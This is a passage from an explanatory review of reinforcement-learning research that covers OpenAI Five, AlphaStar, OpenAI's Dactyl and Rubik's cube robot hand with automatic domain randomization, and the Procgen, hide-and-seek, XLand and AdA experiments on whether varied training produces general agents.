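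To check the method, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and the network. Training took two months and 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth of what the original used. Rerun won over 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when they stopped training it.

Once the team knew the right inputs, settings and schedule, they trained a better agent, Rerun, with a fifth of the compute OpenAI Five had used, which shows how much of the original compute went into finding out what to build. This supports the view that a simple algorithm is enough, since Rerun needed none of the surgeries. But Rerun's setup took people ten months of trial and error to find. The order in which the original agent encountered parts of the game also mattered in at least one case. Divine Rapier is a powerful item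 that falls to the ground when its owner dies, where an enemy can pick it up. Agents trained from scratch with access to it got worse once they started using it, and they kept improving when the team banned it. The original agent had encountered the item only late in training, after a change in how teammates shared rewards.

The original agent also levelled off below Rerun's strength, although it had trained for much longer. Berner and colleagues left the reason open. One possible explanation is that networks trained by reinforcement learning gradually lose the ability to learn from new data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (Nikishin, Oh and colleagues, 2023) found that this caused performance to stall in some Atari games, but it did not study Dota. If this also happened to OpenAI Five, training a single network for longer reduced its ability to learn, an effect that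 total compute does not capture.

### What extra compute bought

The team measured skill with a rating called TrueSkill. On its scale, a random player scores 0, a simple scripted bot about 105, and the version that beat OG 254. A gap of 8.3 points means the stronger side wins about 80 percent of games. Full-size runs were too expensive to repeat, so most experiments used a batch an eighth the size of Rerun's and covered about the first week of training.

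A batch of 983,040 timesteps, eight times the baseline, required eight times the hardware and reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times faster, so the total compute needed to reach that level rose about 3.2 times. At the smaller batch size, Rerun might have taken five months instead of two. The speedup was larger at higher ratings, so Berner and colleagues speculated that it could approach eightfold later in training. They had not tested this, and they hadn't tuned the other settings separately for each batch size.

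At OpenAI Five's scale, learning went best when the data was fresh and the system used each piece about once. The system published a new version of the policy about once a minute, and when the team delayed the data by about eight versions, or a few minutes, training slowed considerably. PPO allows several updates on one batch, but using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and a run that used each piece about six times stalled below a rating of 75, worse than the scripted bot. Berner and colleagues concluded that, early in training at least, the quality of the data mattered even more than the amount of compute.

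Training OpenAI Five to gain skill from extra machines took a lot of engineering. OpenAI described achieving and using that scale as the bulk of its research effort.

**Longer horizons.** Berner and colleagues expressed the discount factor $\gamma$ as a length of time, the horizon over which rewards count:

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where $T$ is the 0.133 seconds of game time between decisions. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the horizon would be only 13 seconds. They took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with longer ones. It won more often as the horizon grew, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank.

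Each update adjusted the memory over just 16 timesteps, or about two seconds of play, but the value function let PPO learn from longer-term effects. If destroying a tower makes a win more likely, the predicted return rises as soon as the tower falls, so PPO can reinforce the actions that led to its fall without waiting for the end of the game. OpenAI had expected long horizons to need hierarchical methods, which proved wrong, at least for this game.

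### What people built by hand

OpenAI made the value function easier to learn by giving the agent much more frequent feedback than wins and losses. Each hero earned 5 points for a win, lost 1 for dying, and initially received 0.006 for every coin of gold. Other rewards covered damage to buildings, experience and health. The program subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, and it shrank everything except the reward for winning by a factor of $0.6$ for every ten minutes of play. By the thirtieth minute, 1,000 gold was worth only about 1.3 points, down from 6 at the start of the game. A setting called "team spirit" determined how much of its reward a hero shared with its teammates, and OpenAI raised it during training.

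Team members chose these rewards at the start from their own knowledge of Dota. Berner and colleagues also tried a small run that rewarded only winning and losing. It reached a rating of 155, enough to beat the scripted bot consistently, but it learned much more slowly and remained far below the 254 of the version that beat OG. In an earlier experiment with the one-against-one game, OpenAI found that training on wins alone was about ten times slower and reached the level of semi-professionals. These results suggest that the detailed reward mainly reduced the compute needed. But nobody has shown that rewarding wins alone could have produced a champion, since neither run got that far.

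The team also wrote rules for several decisions that a human player makes:

- which items a hero buys and which it keeps ready for use
- the order in which a hero improves its abilities
- the movements of the courier that delivers items
- the choice of heroes before the game, for which a search program used the agent's own predictions of who would win

Berner and colleagues believed that the agent would have played better without the first three sets of rules, but left them in place because the agent was already superhuman. They had also found that letting an agent make a decision itself could fail, because it might quickly learn never to use a new action and so never discover the few situations where that action helps.

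The agent also received simplified inputs, in the form of lists of positions, health values and cooldowns instead of pixels. It saw all of them at every step, while a human has to click around the map to find them. The stated reasons were to focus on strategy and to avoid rendering every frame, which would have multiplied the compute many times over. The agent reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, close to the roughly 250 typical of humans, so its advantage probably didn't come mainly from speed.

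The most serious restriction for the breadth claim was that OpenAI Five played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Berner and colleagues found that early training was only about 20 percent slower with 80 heroes than with 17, and suggested that an agent with the larger pool would need about 20 percent more training to reach a similar level. But OpenAI had earlier trained with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, and reported that the agent's play with the new heroes had reached about the 95th percentile of human players and was improving too slowly to become professional in time for the match. It did not know whether the cause was the network's size, the choice of opponents or too little training. Measurements from the first week of a run are a poor guide to the last stretch, when the agent needs expertise with each hero.

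Later work on Honor of Kings, a similar but somewhat simpler mobile game, supports this caution. *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022), which introduced a training environment built around the game, compares playing a different hero to playing a different game. In *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a team at the Chinese company Tencent reported beating top human players with a pool of 40 heroes. The team combined existing and new techniques, including a staged form of self-play, having one network learn from several specialist "teacher" networks, and tree search. Choosing heroes also becomes harder as the pool grows. OpenAI could evaluate all 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams from 17 heroes, but *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) gives $1.56 \times 10^{16}$ possible line-ups for a full game of Honor of Kings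 with 113 heroes, far too many for an exhaustive search.

### AlphaStar's different recipe

DeepMind's StarCraft agent AlphaStar, which appeared at the same time, is the closest comparison. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*) also used an LSTM at the core of a network of similar size (139 million weights), but trained it quite differently.

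| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | Used only to vary which items heroes buy | 971,000 recorded games, which the agent first learned to imitate |
| Reward | Winning, plus gold, kills, buildings and so on | Winning, plus a bonus for following strategies sampled from human games |
| Opponents | Itself and its own past versions | A league of 12 agents in training and their past versions, with some agents trained to find weaknesses in others |
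| Restrictions on the game | 17 of 117 heroes, some items removed | None on the rules, but limits on the agent's view and speed of action |

After imitation alone, AlphaStar ranked above 84 percent of human players. After 44 days in the league, it ranked above 99.8 percent.

Vinyals and colleagues explained why they didn't start from random play. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will at first lose more often if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps that make aircraft worthwhile. The agent learns from human games that such strategies exist, and a penalty for drifting too far from human play keeps it using them. In a simplified test, an agent trained without human data reached an Elo rating of 149, below the weakest built-in bot (418), while the agent with the full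 set of human data reached 1,540. Plain self-play gave nearly as high a rating as the best mixture of opponents, but the agent trained that way more often forgot how to beat its earlier versions.

OpenAI Five shows that training on human games is not always necessary, but both teams had to use knowledge about the game to solve exploration. OpenAI put that knowledge into the reward, the item scripts and the randomised training games, while DeepMind took it from human play. The AlphaStar result makes it harder to treat OpenAI Five as proof that self-play and compute suffice for games of this kind, although nobody tested whether PPO with a detailed reward would have failed at StarCraft. Berner and colleagues hypothesised only that their methods would solve any two-team, zero-sum game that developers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies at once.

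### Signs of planning

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), three members of the Dota project, investigated whether the agent had developed plans by itself, without anyone programming longer routines into it. They trained small additional networks, called decoders, to read the LSTM's memory and predict future events, such as whether a hero would help destroy a particular tower.

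The target for each prediction was 1 just before the event and was multiplied by $1 - 1/900$ for each earlier step. An event one minute (450 steps) away had a target of about 0.61, and an event that never came had a target near 0. On 1,000 self-play games, decoders attached to later versions of the agent could predict objectives further ahead than those attached to earlier versions. In the games against OG, predictions of attacks on buildings appeared 30 to 90 seconds beforehand. In one case the decoder predicted an attack on a tower and the heroes approached it, but the prediction disappeared after an enemy arrived to defend the tower.

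So the memory held information about what the team would do next, but this doesn't show that the agent followed a plan. A spectator who sees five heroes walking towards a tower can also predict an attack. To show that the memory directed the attack, Raiman and colleagues would have had to change its contents and see whether the heroes went somewhere else, which they did not do. Their analysis of the OG games was also qualitative. The memory finding is consistent with the horizon experiments, in which the agent benefited from rewards minutes away, but it doesn't establish whether the agent pursued goals or reacted well from moment to moment in ways that added up to a sensible strategy.

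### Did it learn to learn?

Berner and colleagues did not test for meta-learning. OpenAI Five met some of the conditions for it, since it had a large memory and trained on games that varied in their heroes, items, starting strength and opponents. But the agent could observe much of this variation directly. Its inputs listed the heroes and even some of each game's random settings, such as the health of a powerful neutral monster and the areas of the map to which heroes were assigned. Like the light in the bandit example, such inputs leave the agent with less to work out using its memory.

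The agent could not directly observe its opponents' habits or anything outside its team's view. If it noticed during a game that its opponents always defended late, and exploited this, it would be learning in the inner loop. Training gave it some reason to do this, because it sometimes played older versions of itself. However, each update reached back only 16 timesteps through the memory, so there was little direct pressure to store a clue that would become useful minutes later. The pressure came mostly through the value function, whose predictions improve when the memory holds anything that helps to predict the result.

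Two observations come closest to evidence of adaptation. For a time the inputs left out the zones where one hero's "shrapnel" rains down, and OpenAI saw the agent learn to walk out of them, apparently because its health was falling. The agent was inferring something it couldn't see, but a response to falling health is enough to explain this. The agent also played reasonably well with human teammates without further training, although it had trained only with copies of itself. OpenAI called this zero-shot transfer. It shows some robustness to unfamiliar partners, but would show learning only if the agent had cooperated better as it played with them.

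A direct test would pit the agent against an opponent with a fixed, unusual weakness and measure whether it exploited the weakness more as the game went on. The control would be the same agent with its memory erased every minute or so. If both did equally well, the apparent adaptation would be a skill already stored in the weights.

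## Did OpenAI's robot hand learn to learn?

The agent whose memory OpenAI erased in the middle of a task was a robot hand, not a Dota player. The hand is also a better place to look for learning to learn than Dota, because its policy can't observe most of what varies between training episodes, such as the object's weight.

### Turning a block

The work began with Dactyl, a system that Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues described in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). They trained a policy for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom. The hand had been on sale since 2005 but was very hard to control. It had to turn a block in its palm until the block matched a target orientation, and then it received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row. The reward was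 the reduction in the angle to the target, plus 5 for reaching it and minus 20 for a drop.

The team used OpenAI Five's distributed PPO program unchanged, but with far less hardware (8 GPUs and 6,144 processor cores) and a much smaller network. This setup generated about two years of simulated experience per hour. Training on the physical hand was impractical because PPO needs millions of samples and the hand kept breaking.

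The simulator only approximated the hand. For example, it moved the joints directly instead of through tendons and treated soft contacts as rigid. The team therefore used domain randomization, which trains the policy in many versions of the simulator in the hope that it will also work on the real hand. Each episode used different physics, with masses between 0.5 and 1.5 times the measured values, friction between 0.7 and 1.3 times, and block dimensions within 5 percent.

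On the real hand, the policy reached a median of 13 targets in a row over ten trials, compared with 50 in simulation. A policy trained without randomization reached a median of 0 there. With randomization, training took about 100 years of simulated experience to reach the same performance in simulation, instead of 3 without it.

The theory of meta-learning predicts that memory helps only when something hidden varies between episodes, and the results fit this prediction. Policies with and without memory learned equally well in simulation when nothing was randomized. When trained with randomization, the policy with an LSTM reached its median of 13 on the real hand, while two versions without memory in the policy reached 3.5 and 3. After five seconds of simulated handling, Andrychowicz and colleagues could also use the LSTM's state to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average,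 and they were right in 80 percent of cases.

The evidence from the real hand is noisy. Each policy had only ten trials, and the best policy's results ranged from 1 to 50 rotations in a row. The team also tested the three designs at different times, and repairs in between could have changed the hand. The skill was also narrow. After further training with an octagonal prism, the policy reached a median of only 5 rotations, and the team never got more than a few in a row with a sphere.

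### How automatic domain randomization works

OpenAI's goal since 2017 had been to solve a Rubik's cube with the hand. It managed this in simulation within about two months, but making it work on the robot took more than two years. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, attributed their eventual success partly to automatic domain randomization (ADR), which replaces hand-picked ranges with ranges that grow as the policy improves. For policy training, it works as follows:

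1. Every randomized property starts at a single value, measured from the real robot where possible. The policy first learns the task in this one environment.
2. In half of the episodes, the program picks one property at random and fixes it at the lower or upper end of its current range. It draws all the others from within their ranges.
3. The program records how many targets the policy reaches in a row. After 240 such results for one end of one range, it takes the average.
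4. If the average is at least 20, the program moves that end outwards by 0.02, in the method's internal units. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the end inwards by the same amount. Otherwise the range stays as it is.

The cube's size is $x_0 e^{0.15\lambda}$, where $x_0$ is the starting size and $\lambda$ is the internal number. One step outwards enlarges the biggest cube by only 0.3 percent. By the end of training, the cube's size ranged from 49 to 66 millimetres around an average of 57, so reaching the upper end took about fifty successful steps. Gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared.

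Akkaya and colleagues measured the overall breadth of the training environments by ADR entropy:

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of randomized properties, and $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the two ends of range $i$. The unit is nats per dimension, so a rise of 0.69 means the ranges have, on average, doubled in width.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand*, the 2019 blog post that announced the result, OpenAI hypothesized that training in an endless variety of environments forces a policy to learn a procedure for adapting during use. Its reasoning was that a network of limited size can't memorize a solution for each environment, and no single way of moving works in all of them.

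The second condition matters more. As with the bandits, identifying its environment helps the policy only if different environments require different behaviour. When the ranges are narrow, one cautious grip may work in every environment, but as they widen, a policy that detects a slippery cube and changes its grip gets more reward than one that doesn't. The variety was still limited, because ADR widened the ranges of a few dozen properties that engineers had listed, and Akkaya and colleagues described it only as a first step towards unbounded complexity.

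Akkaya and colleagues added small networks with random weights to cover effects that nobody had listed. These networks interfered with the hand's actions and pushed the cube about, and their weights changed every episode. They worked better than opponents trained to make the policy fail, which the researchers thought was because random networks provide more variety.

Growing the ranges gradually also sped up training. Policies trained from scratch on fixed ranges learned more slowly than policies trained with ADR, and the wider the ranges, the longer training took.

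### Results on the real hand

Akkaya and colleagues measured the effect of wider ranges on the block task, again with ten trials per policy.

| Policy | ADR entropy | Mean targets in a row, real hand | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked ranges | at most −0.348 | 2.7 | 1 |
| ADR, small | −0.881 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ADR, medium | −0.135 | 3.2 | 2 |
| ADR, large | 0.126 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| ADR, XL | 0.305 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
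| ADR, XXL | 0.393 | 32.0 | 42 |

The XXL policy's ranges were on average about 3.6 times as wide as the small policy's. But breadth and training time rose together, because the small, medium and large policies are snapshots of a single training run, and the XL and XXL policies trained for longer with more compute. The fairest comparison is between the large ADR policy and the one with hand-picked ranges, which had the same network, settings and training time of about 14 days. The ADR policy scored 13.3 and the other scored 2.7.

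The 2018 policy is a less reliable baseline. It averaged 18.8 when new but only 4.0 when the team reran it in 2019, presumably because the hand and the simulation had changed.

Wider training ranges can also help without any learning during use. The network that estimated the cube's position from camera images had no memory. When it was trained without randomization, its error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 on real ones. Randomization cut the error on real images to about 8 degrees. So the improvement in the table doesn't by itself show that the policies learned to learn.

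For the Rubik's cube, OpenAI ran the same PPO system on 64 GPUs and 29,440 processor cores for several months, generating about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Existing software called Kociemba's algorithm chose the moves. The policy was trained to carry them out by either turning the top face or flipping the whole cube to put another face on top.

To save labour, the team started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard as solving it. Every trial used the same standard random scramble, which required 26 face turns and 17 flips, or 43 successes in a row. A trial counted as half complete after 22 successes.

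| Policy | How it sensed the cube's faces | Mean successes | Half of scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked ranges | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, XL | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, XXL | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, XXL | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Each row covers ten trials, so 20 percent means the hand completed two full scrambles. A third trial stopped one success short. In every row, cameras located the cube and a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips, so "Cameras" in the last row means only that the cube had no sensors of its own. Very few cubes need 26 quarter turns to solve, so the full test was harder than solving a typical cube.

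Scale was only one reason for the improvement. The team had also rebuilt parts of the hand, modelled its tendons and measured its joints more carefully. On a simplified cube with only two moving faces, a policy trained in the improved simulator averaged 14.3 turns on the real hand, about three times the 4.8 averaged by a policy trained in the old simulator.

### Wiping the memory and breaking a joint

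Akkaya and colleagues tested for learning directly by running 10,000 simulated trials in which the policy flipped the cube up to 50 times. If the policy learned about its environment during a trial, its flips should get faster. The flips did speed up, settling at about 4 seconds each, roughly 1.6 seconds faster than the first. The team counted only trials that reached all 50 flips. Otherwise, trials in difficult environments would have ended early, and even a policy that couldn't adapt would have appeared to speed up.

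Some of the 1.6 seconds comes from the starting position, which was random and often awkward. The changes that Akkaya and colleagues made after the tenth and thirtieth flips are more informative.

One experiment wiped the LSTM's memory without changing the environment. The next flips took longer, and then the policy sped up again. This shows that the hand's policy was using its memory, and the study of OpenAI Five's memory had no such intervention. But wiping the memory also removes short-term information that the policy's inputs don't include, such as how fast the cube is moving. The slowdown could therefore mean only that the policy briefly lacked this information.

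Another experiment answers most of that objection. The team kept the policy's memory and drew new physics from the same ranges, so the new environment was on average no harder than the old one. The flips slowed down again, and the policy failed more often than it did after a memory wipe. Akkaya and colleagues think the policy was taking actions suited to the old physics. It then adjusted to the new physics with its weights frozen.

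In the third experiment, Akkaya and colleagues disabled a random joint of the hand. Failures jumped and then gradually became rarer, but the policy never did as well as one that had started with a broken joint. They suggested two explanations: the policy's memory may have become stuck on information from before the break, or the policy that started with a broken joint may have had more time to adapt. Even that policy never matched one with an intact hand. Broken joints weren't among the properties randomized in training, but the random networks did interfere with some joints more than others, so this test was at most a modest step beyond the training environments.

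The team also trained small networks, called probes, to predict from the LSTM's memory whether a property of the environment, such as the size of the cube, was above or below average. At the start of a trial the probes did little better than guessing, but within seconds some were right more than 80 percent of the time. Probes for the mass of the Rubik's cube were right only 50 to 60 percent of the time, perhaps because mass matters less when the policy turns the cube slowly. The block policy, which tossed its block around, stored more information about mass.

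A probe predicted which of eight equal bins contained the cube's size. Its uncertainty fell from 3 bits to about 2 in under five seconds, equivalent to narrowing eight equally likely bins to four, and then levelled off. Akkaya and colleagues took this to mean that the policy stores only as much information as it needs.

Among policies trained on the block, the size probe was more accurate for those trained on wider ranges, with 68 percent accuracy for the small ADR policy, 75 for the medium, 79 for the large and 83 for the XL. This would be expected if variety encourages a policy to learn about its environment. But the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, and no experiment separated the two effects.

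### Is this meta-learning?

Akkaya and colleagues defined meta-learning narrowly. Each of their policies trained on a single task, so they used the term to mean learning about the environment's dynamics, or how it responds to actions. They noted that other fields call this online system identification. Engineers can program this ability explicitly, but here it emerged from training an LSTM with PPO in varied simulations.

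The experiments support the claim in a limited sense. The policy was told the goal at every step and the reward never changed, so it only had to find out how this particular hand and cube behaved, which depended mostly on a few dozen hidden physical quantities. That covers many more possibilities than a two-armed bandit but far fewer than learning a new game. A policy that had learned to handle cubes in general would not need further training for a prism, and OpenAI did not show that the Rubik's cube policy could handle any object other than a cube.

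The experiments on learning also took place entirely in simulation. On the real hand, Akkaya and colleagues noticed that the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, but they did not measure this. One would expect early drops if the policy still had to learn the cube's dynamics. The best evidence that adaptation helped on a real robot is still the 2018 comparison of policies with and without memory.

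### The dispute over "solving" the cube

OpenAI wrote in its blog post that it had "trained a pair of neural networks to solve the Rubik's Cube". MIT Technology Review's headline ran *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a longstanding critic of claims about deep learning, called the post misleading. Wiltz (2019), in *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, reported his main objections:

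- a standard algorithm, and not the neural networks, worked out the solution
- the success rate on the hardest scrambles was only 20 percent
- the team had not shown that the skill extended to other objects
- both the cube and the hand had been modified, and the cube contained sensors

Marcus called the work itself impressive and suggested a title such as "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning".

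In OpenAI's defense, its post was open about several of these points. It named Kociemba's algorithm, gave the 60 and 20 percent success rates and explained in a footnote that the networks learned only perception and dexterity. Last Week in AI's *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* also noted that the post and the paper had both made the solver's role clear. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed has the AI* reproduced an exchange in which Sutskever complained of "bad faith criticism" and Marcus replied that his points were facts. Zachary Lipton, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the research interesting but objected to announcing it with "weapons-grade press releases".

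Marcus was largely right about the sensors. He said the success rate on a fully scrambled cube was zero without them. Wojciech Zaremba, who led OpenAI's robotics team, answered "Not true Gary", although he had also acknowledged that results without sensors were weaker. In the paper's test, the policy that relied on cameras completed none of ten full scrambles and two of ten half scrambles. Where the post gave the 60 and 20 percent figures, it did not mention that they came from the cube with sensors.

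The use of a solver matters least for the scaling argument, because software could already solve the puzzle easily and OpenAI was testing dexterity. The low success rate matters for the mastery claim, because the hand was still unreliable after months of training and 13,000 years of simulated experience. Marcus's point about other objects matters most for the breadth claim, and OpenAI reported no results that answer it.

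### After the cube

OpenAI decided in October 2020 to stop its robotics research, and the news became public the following July. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, Zaremba said that progress was fastest where data was plentiful, and that a shortage of data had held robotics back. The team had expected to "go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning", he said, but he now believed that pretraining, in which a network first learns to predict large amounts of existing data, was about 100 times cheaper for the same gain in ability. He still believed in the team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued with it. An OpenAI spokesperson said that other approaches, such as reinforcement learning with human feedback, were leading to faster progress.

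This was a judgement about cost by a company that wanted to build AGI, and it does not show that the method had reached a limit. But it is some evidence against the claim that the method lacked only money and compute. A simulator can generate any number of years of experience with one cube, but people had to build and calibrate the simulated cube, and would have had to do similar work for each new kind of object.

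Other laboratories have continued to train robot hands in simulation, often with OpenAI's techniques. *Sequential Dexterity* (2023) chains several learned skills, such as grasping an object and turning it in the hand. Several of its hand-picked ranges, including those for mass, friction and object size, match Dactyl's. *Structured Task Solving via Modular Embodied Intelligence* (2025) approaches the Rubik's cube differently. A separate knowledge module works out the moves, and a language model writes code that calls conventional motion-planning routines to carry them out.

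ADR is still in use. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) applies it to a simulated Allegro hand that turns a cube, a task from the 2023 project DeXtreme, and trains each policy on 2 billion frames. It adds a way to guide the policy's exploration with human hand postures while the policy still controls the individual joints. The resulting policies averaged 12.3 targets in a row in simulation, the best of the methods compared. Restricting the policy to movements derived from human postures worked poorly, probably because turning a large cube requires finger positions that people rarely use.

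## Does training on many environments make an agent general?

ADR widened the ranges of a few dozen physical properties, and the robot hand's policy learned to adapt to the values it encountered. Developers can vary much more, including the layout of a level, the opponents, the goal and even the rules of the world. If variety produces breadth, an agent trained on thousands of different games should cope with one it has never played. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tested this with increasingly broad variation.

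### New levels of the same game

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. A program generates the levels of each game, varying the layout, the graphics and where and when objects appear. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million timesteps on a fixed set of between 100 and 100,000 levels, then tested them on levels outside the set.

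In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain number also raised the score on the training levels. In ordinary machine learning, training performance usually falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the improvement to a natural curriculum in a large set of levels, because an agent that can generalize uses what it learned on some levels to get further on others.

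They also tried a setup closer to the usual way of training on Atari games, where an agent sees nearly the same situations every time. The agent played the levels in one fixed order and moved on only after completing the current level. Most agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. So a high score on a fixed game is weak evidence of wider skill.

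Each Procgen agent trained on only one of the 16 games, so the experiment measured breadth only across levels of the same game. The games also need hardly any memory. With enough training levels, an agent can store a general way of playing in its weights, because memorizing 10,000 levels is harder than learning to play. The agent then doesn't have to learn anything during the test.

### Opponents as a source of variety

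Procgen relied on people to write its level generators. Self-play seemed to avoid this work, because each improvement by one side creates a new problem for the other. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, using PPO and the same distributed training system as OpenAI Five.

One to three hiders and one to three seekers played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with boxes, ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could push objects and lock them in place. At each timestep, the hiders received +1 if the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40 percent of each 240-step game, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward. Agents received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps, but six strategies appeared one after another.

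| Strategy | Side | Approximate games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building a fort from boxes and locking them | Hiders | 25 million |
| Moving a ramp to the fort and climbing in | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the area beforehand | Hiders | 110 million |
| Climbing onto a box and "surfing" it to the fort | Seekers | 380 million |
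| Locking every box before building | Hiders | Later still |

Surfing worked only because the simulator let an agent push itself and a box it was holding while standing on the box. The researchers had expected no new strategies after agents learned to lock the ramps. Competition also wasn't enough by itself, because fewer of the six strategies appeared when the environment had less random variation.

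To test whether the agents had gained general abilities, Baker and colleagues gave them five tests with the same objects and controls as in training. In four, they replaced the last layer of the trained network and continued training on the new task. The fifth measured whether the network's memory, with its weights frozen, held the number of boxes that had disappeared behind a wall. They compared the results with those of an untrained network and one trained with bonuses for reaching rarely visited situations.

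The hide-and-seek agents learned somewhat faster and scored higher in three tests: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked spots. They did slightly worse than the bonus-trained network at counting. The last test was to build a shelter around an object. Although the agents had built forts in a great many games, they learned this slightly more slowly than an untrained network and ended at the same level.

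Baker and colleagues believed that the agents' skills were too tied to the original game to reuse, and that the gains came from general features, such as ways of representing objects. They presented the work as a proof of concept and thought this game would probably produce nothing beyond the six strategies. This is a poor result for the breadth claim, because the tests used the same small world and the advantage was modest even there.

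### A space of games

DeepMind varied the goal as well. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a task combines a landscape, a goal for each player and a set of other players. Goals combine simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere" or "be near the black pyramid", with "and" and "or". In hide-and-seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is to avoid being seen. The agent received a camera image and a description of its goal, and earned 1 for each timestep, out of 900, in which the goal was true. It never observed the reward, so it had to judge from the image whether it had succeeded.

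Standard reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of tasks did not work. Most tasks were either too easy or too hard for the agent to learn from, so the program tested every proposed task before using it. The agent and a policy that acted at random each played it ten times, and the program accepted the task only if

- the agent rarely achieved a high score already,
- the agent almost always did better than random play, and
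- random play scored badly.

Other methods adjusted these thresholds during training and encouraged early exploration. Five generations of agents trained in turn, and each began by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. Removing the task filter lowered the agents' score on their weaker tasks by about 65 percent. An agent that lacked both the filter and the exploration method learned nothing useful early in training.

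The fifth generation earned some reward in every held-out task that a human could solve. On 42 hand-designed tasks, including capture the flag, it averaged 585 out of 900. In one of these, the target stood on a raised floor with no ramp up to it, which never happened in training. The agent threw objects about until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and climbed up. This may have been a search for a solution, or just a habit of disturbing things when nothing else worked.

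The agent's failures matched gaps in its training. It fell into chasms with no way out, because every place in its training worlds had an exit. It could not build several ramps in succession. When another player was following it, it never discovered that it could lead that player to the right spot.

Further training worked much better here than it did after hide-and-seek. Stooke and colleagues trained the agent for another 100 million steps, about half an hour, on individual hand-designed tasks. Its average score rose from 39 percent of the maximum to 77 percent, while an agent trained from scratch reached 9 percent in the same time. The pretrained agent also learned to lead the following player in an easier version of that task. These results support the claim that varied training makes an agent more broadly capable, at least within one simulated world.

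These results support the claim about simple methods less well. DeepMind used V-MPO instead of PPO and designed part of the network around the "and/or" structure of the goals. Replacing that part with a plainer design reduced performance by about 30 percent. But the task filter contained no knowledge about particular games, so it could be part of a general method.

### Learning a hidden rule in minutes

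The XLand agent applied skills it already had, while its successor, AdA ("Adaptive Agent"), had to learn during the test. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, which described AdA, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules for changing objects to XLand. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a purple cube may replace them. The program often hid some or all of these rules from the agent.

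As in the RL² design from 2016, the agent's memory carried over from one attempt at a task to the next. The agent got one to six attempts at each task, and each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds.

From more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks, Bauer and colleagues drew a pool of 25 billion. They tried two ways of choosing tasks from it. One resembled the earlier filter, but compared the agent with a policy that did nothing. The other, prioritized level replay, worked as follows:

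1. The program keeps an archive of fixed size, containing the tasks with the highest estimated regret. Regret is the difference between what the agent scored and what it could have scored.
2. With a set probability, it picks a task from the archive and trains the agent on it.
3. Otherwise it draws a new task from the pool and estimates the agent's regret there. If this is higher than the lowest value in the archive, the new task replaces that one.

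The estimate uses only the agent's last attempt, so tasks that the agent solves after a few tries drop out and tasks that remain difficult after practice stay. Both methods did far better than picking tasks at random, and replay did best, particularly when the agent had many attempts. Tasks became more complex during training, although nobody had scheduled this.

The type of memory also mattered. A recurrent network the same size as AdA's Transformer failed to adapt, but adding attention to it recovered most of the difference. Recurrent memory had been enough for bandits and the robot hand, but not for XLand's longer and more varied tasks.

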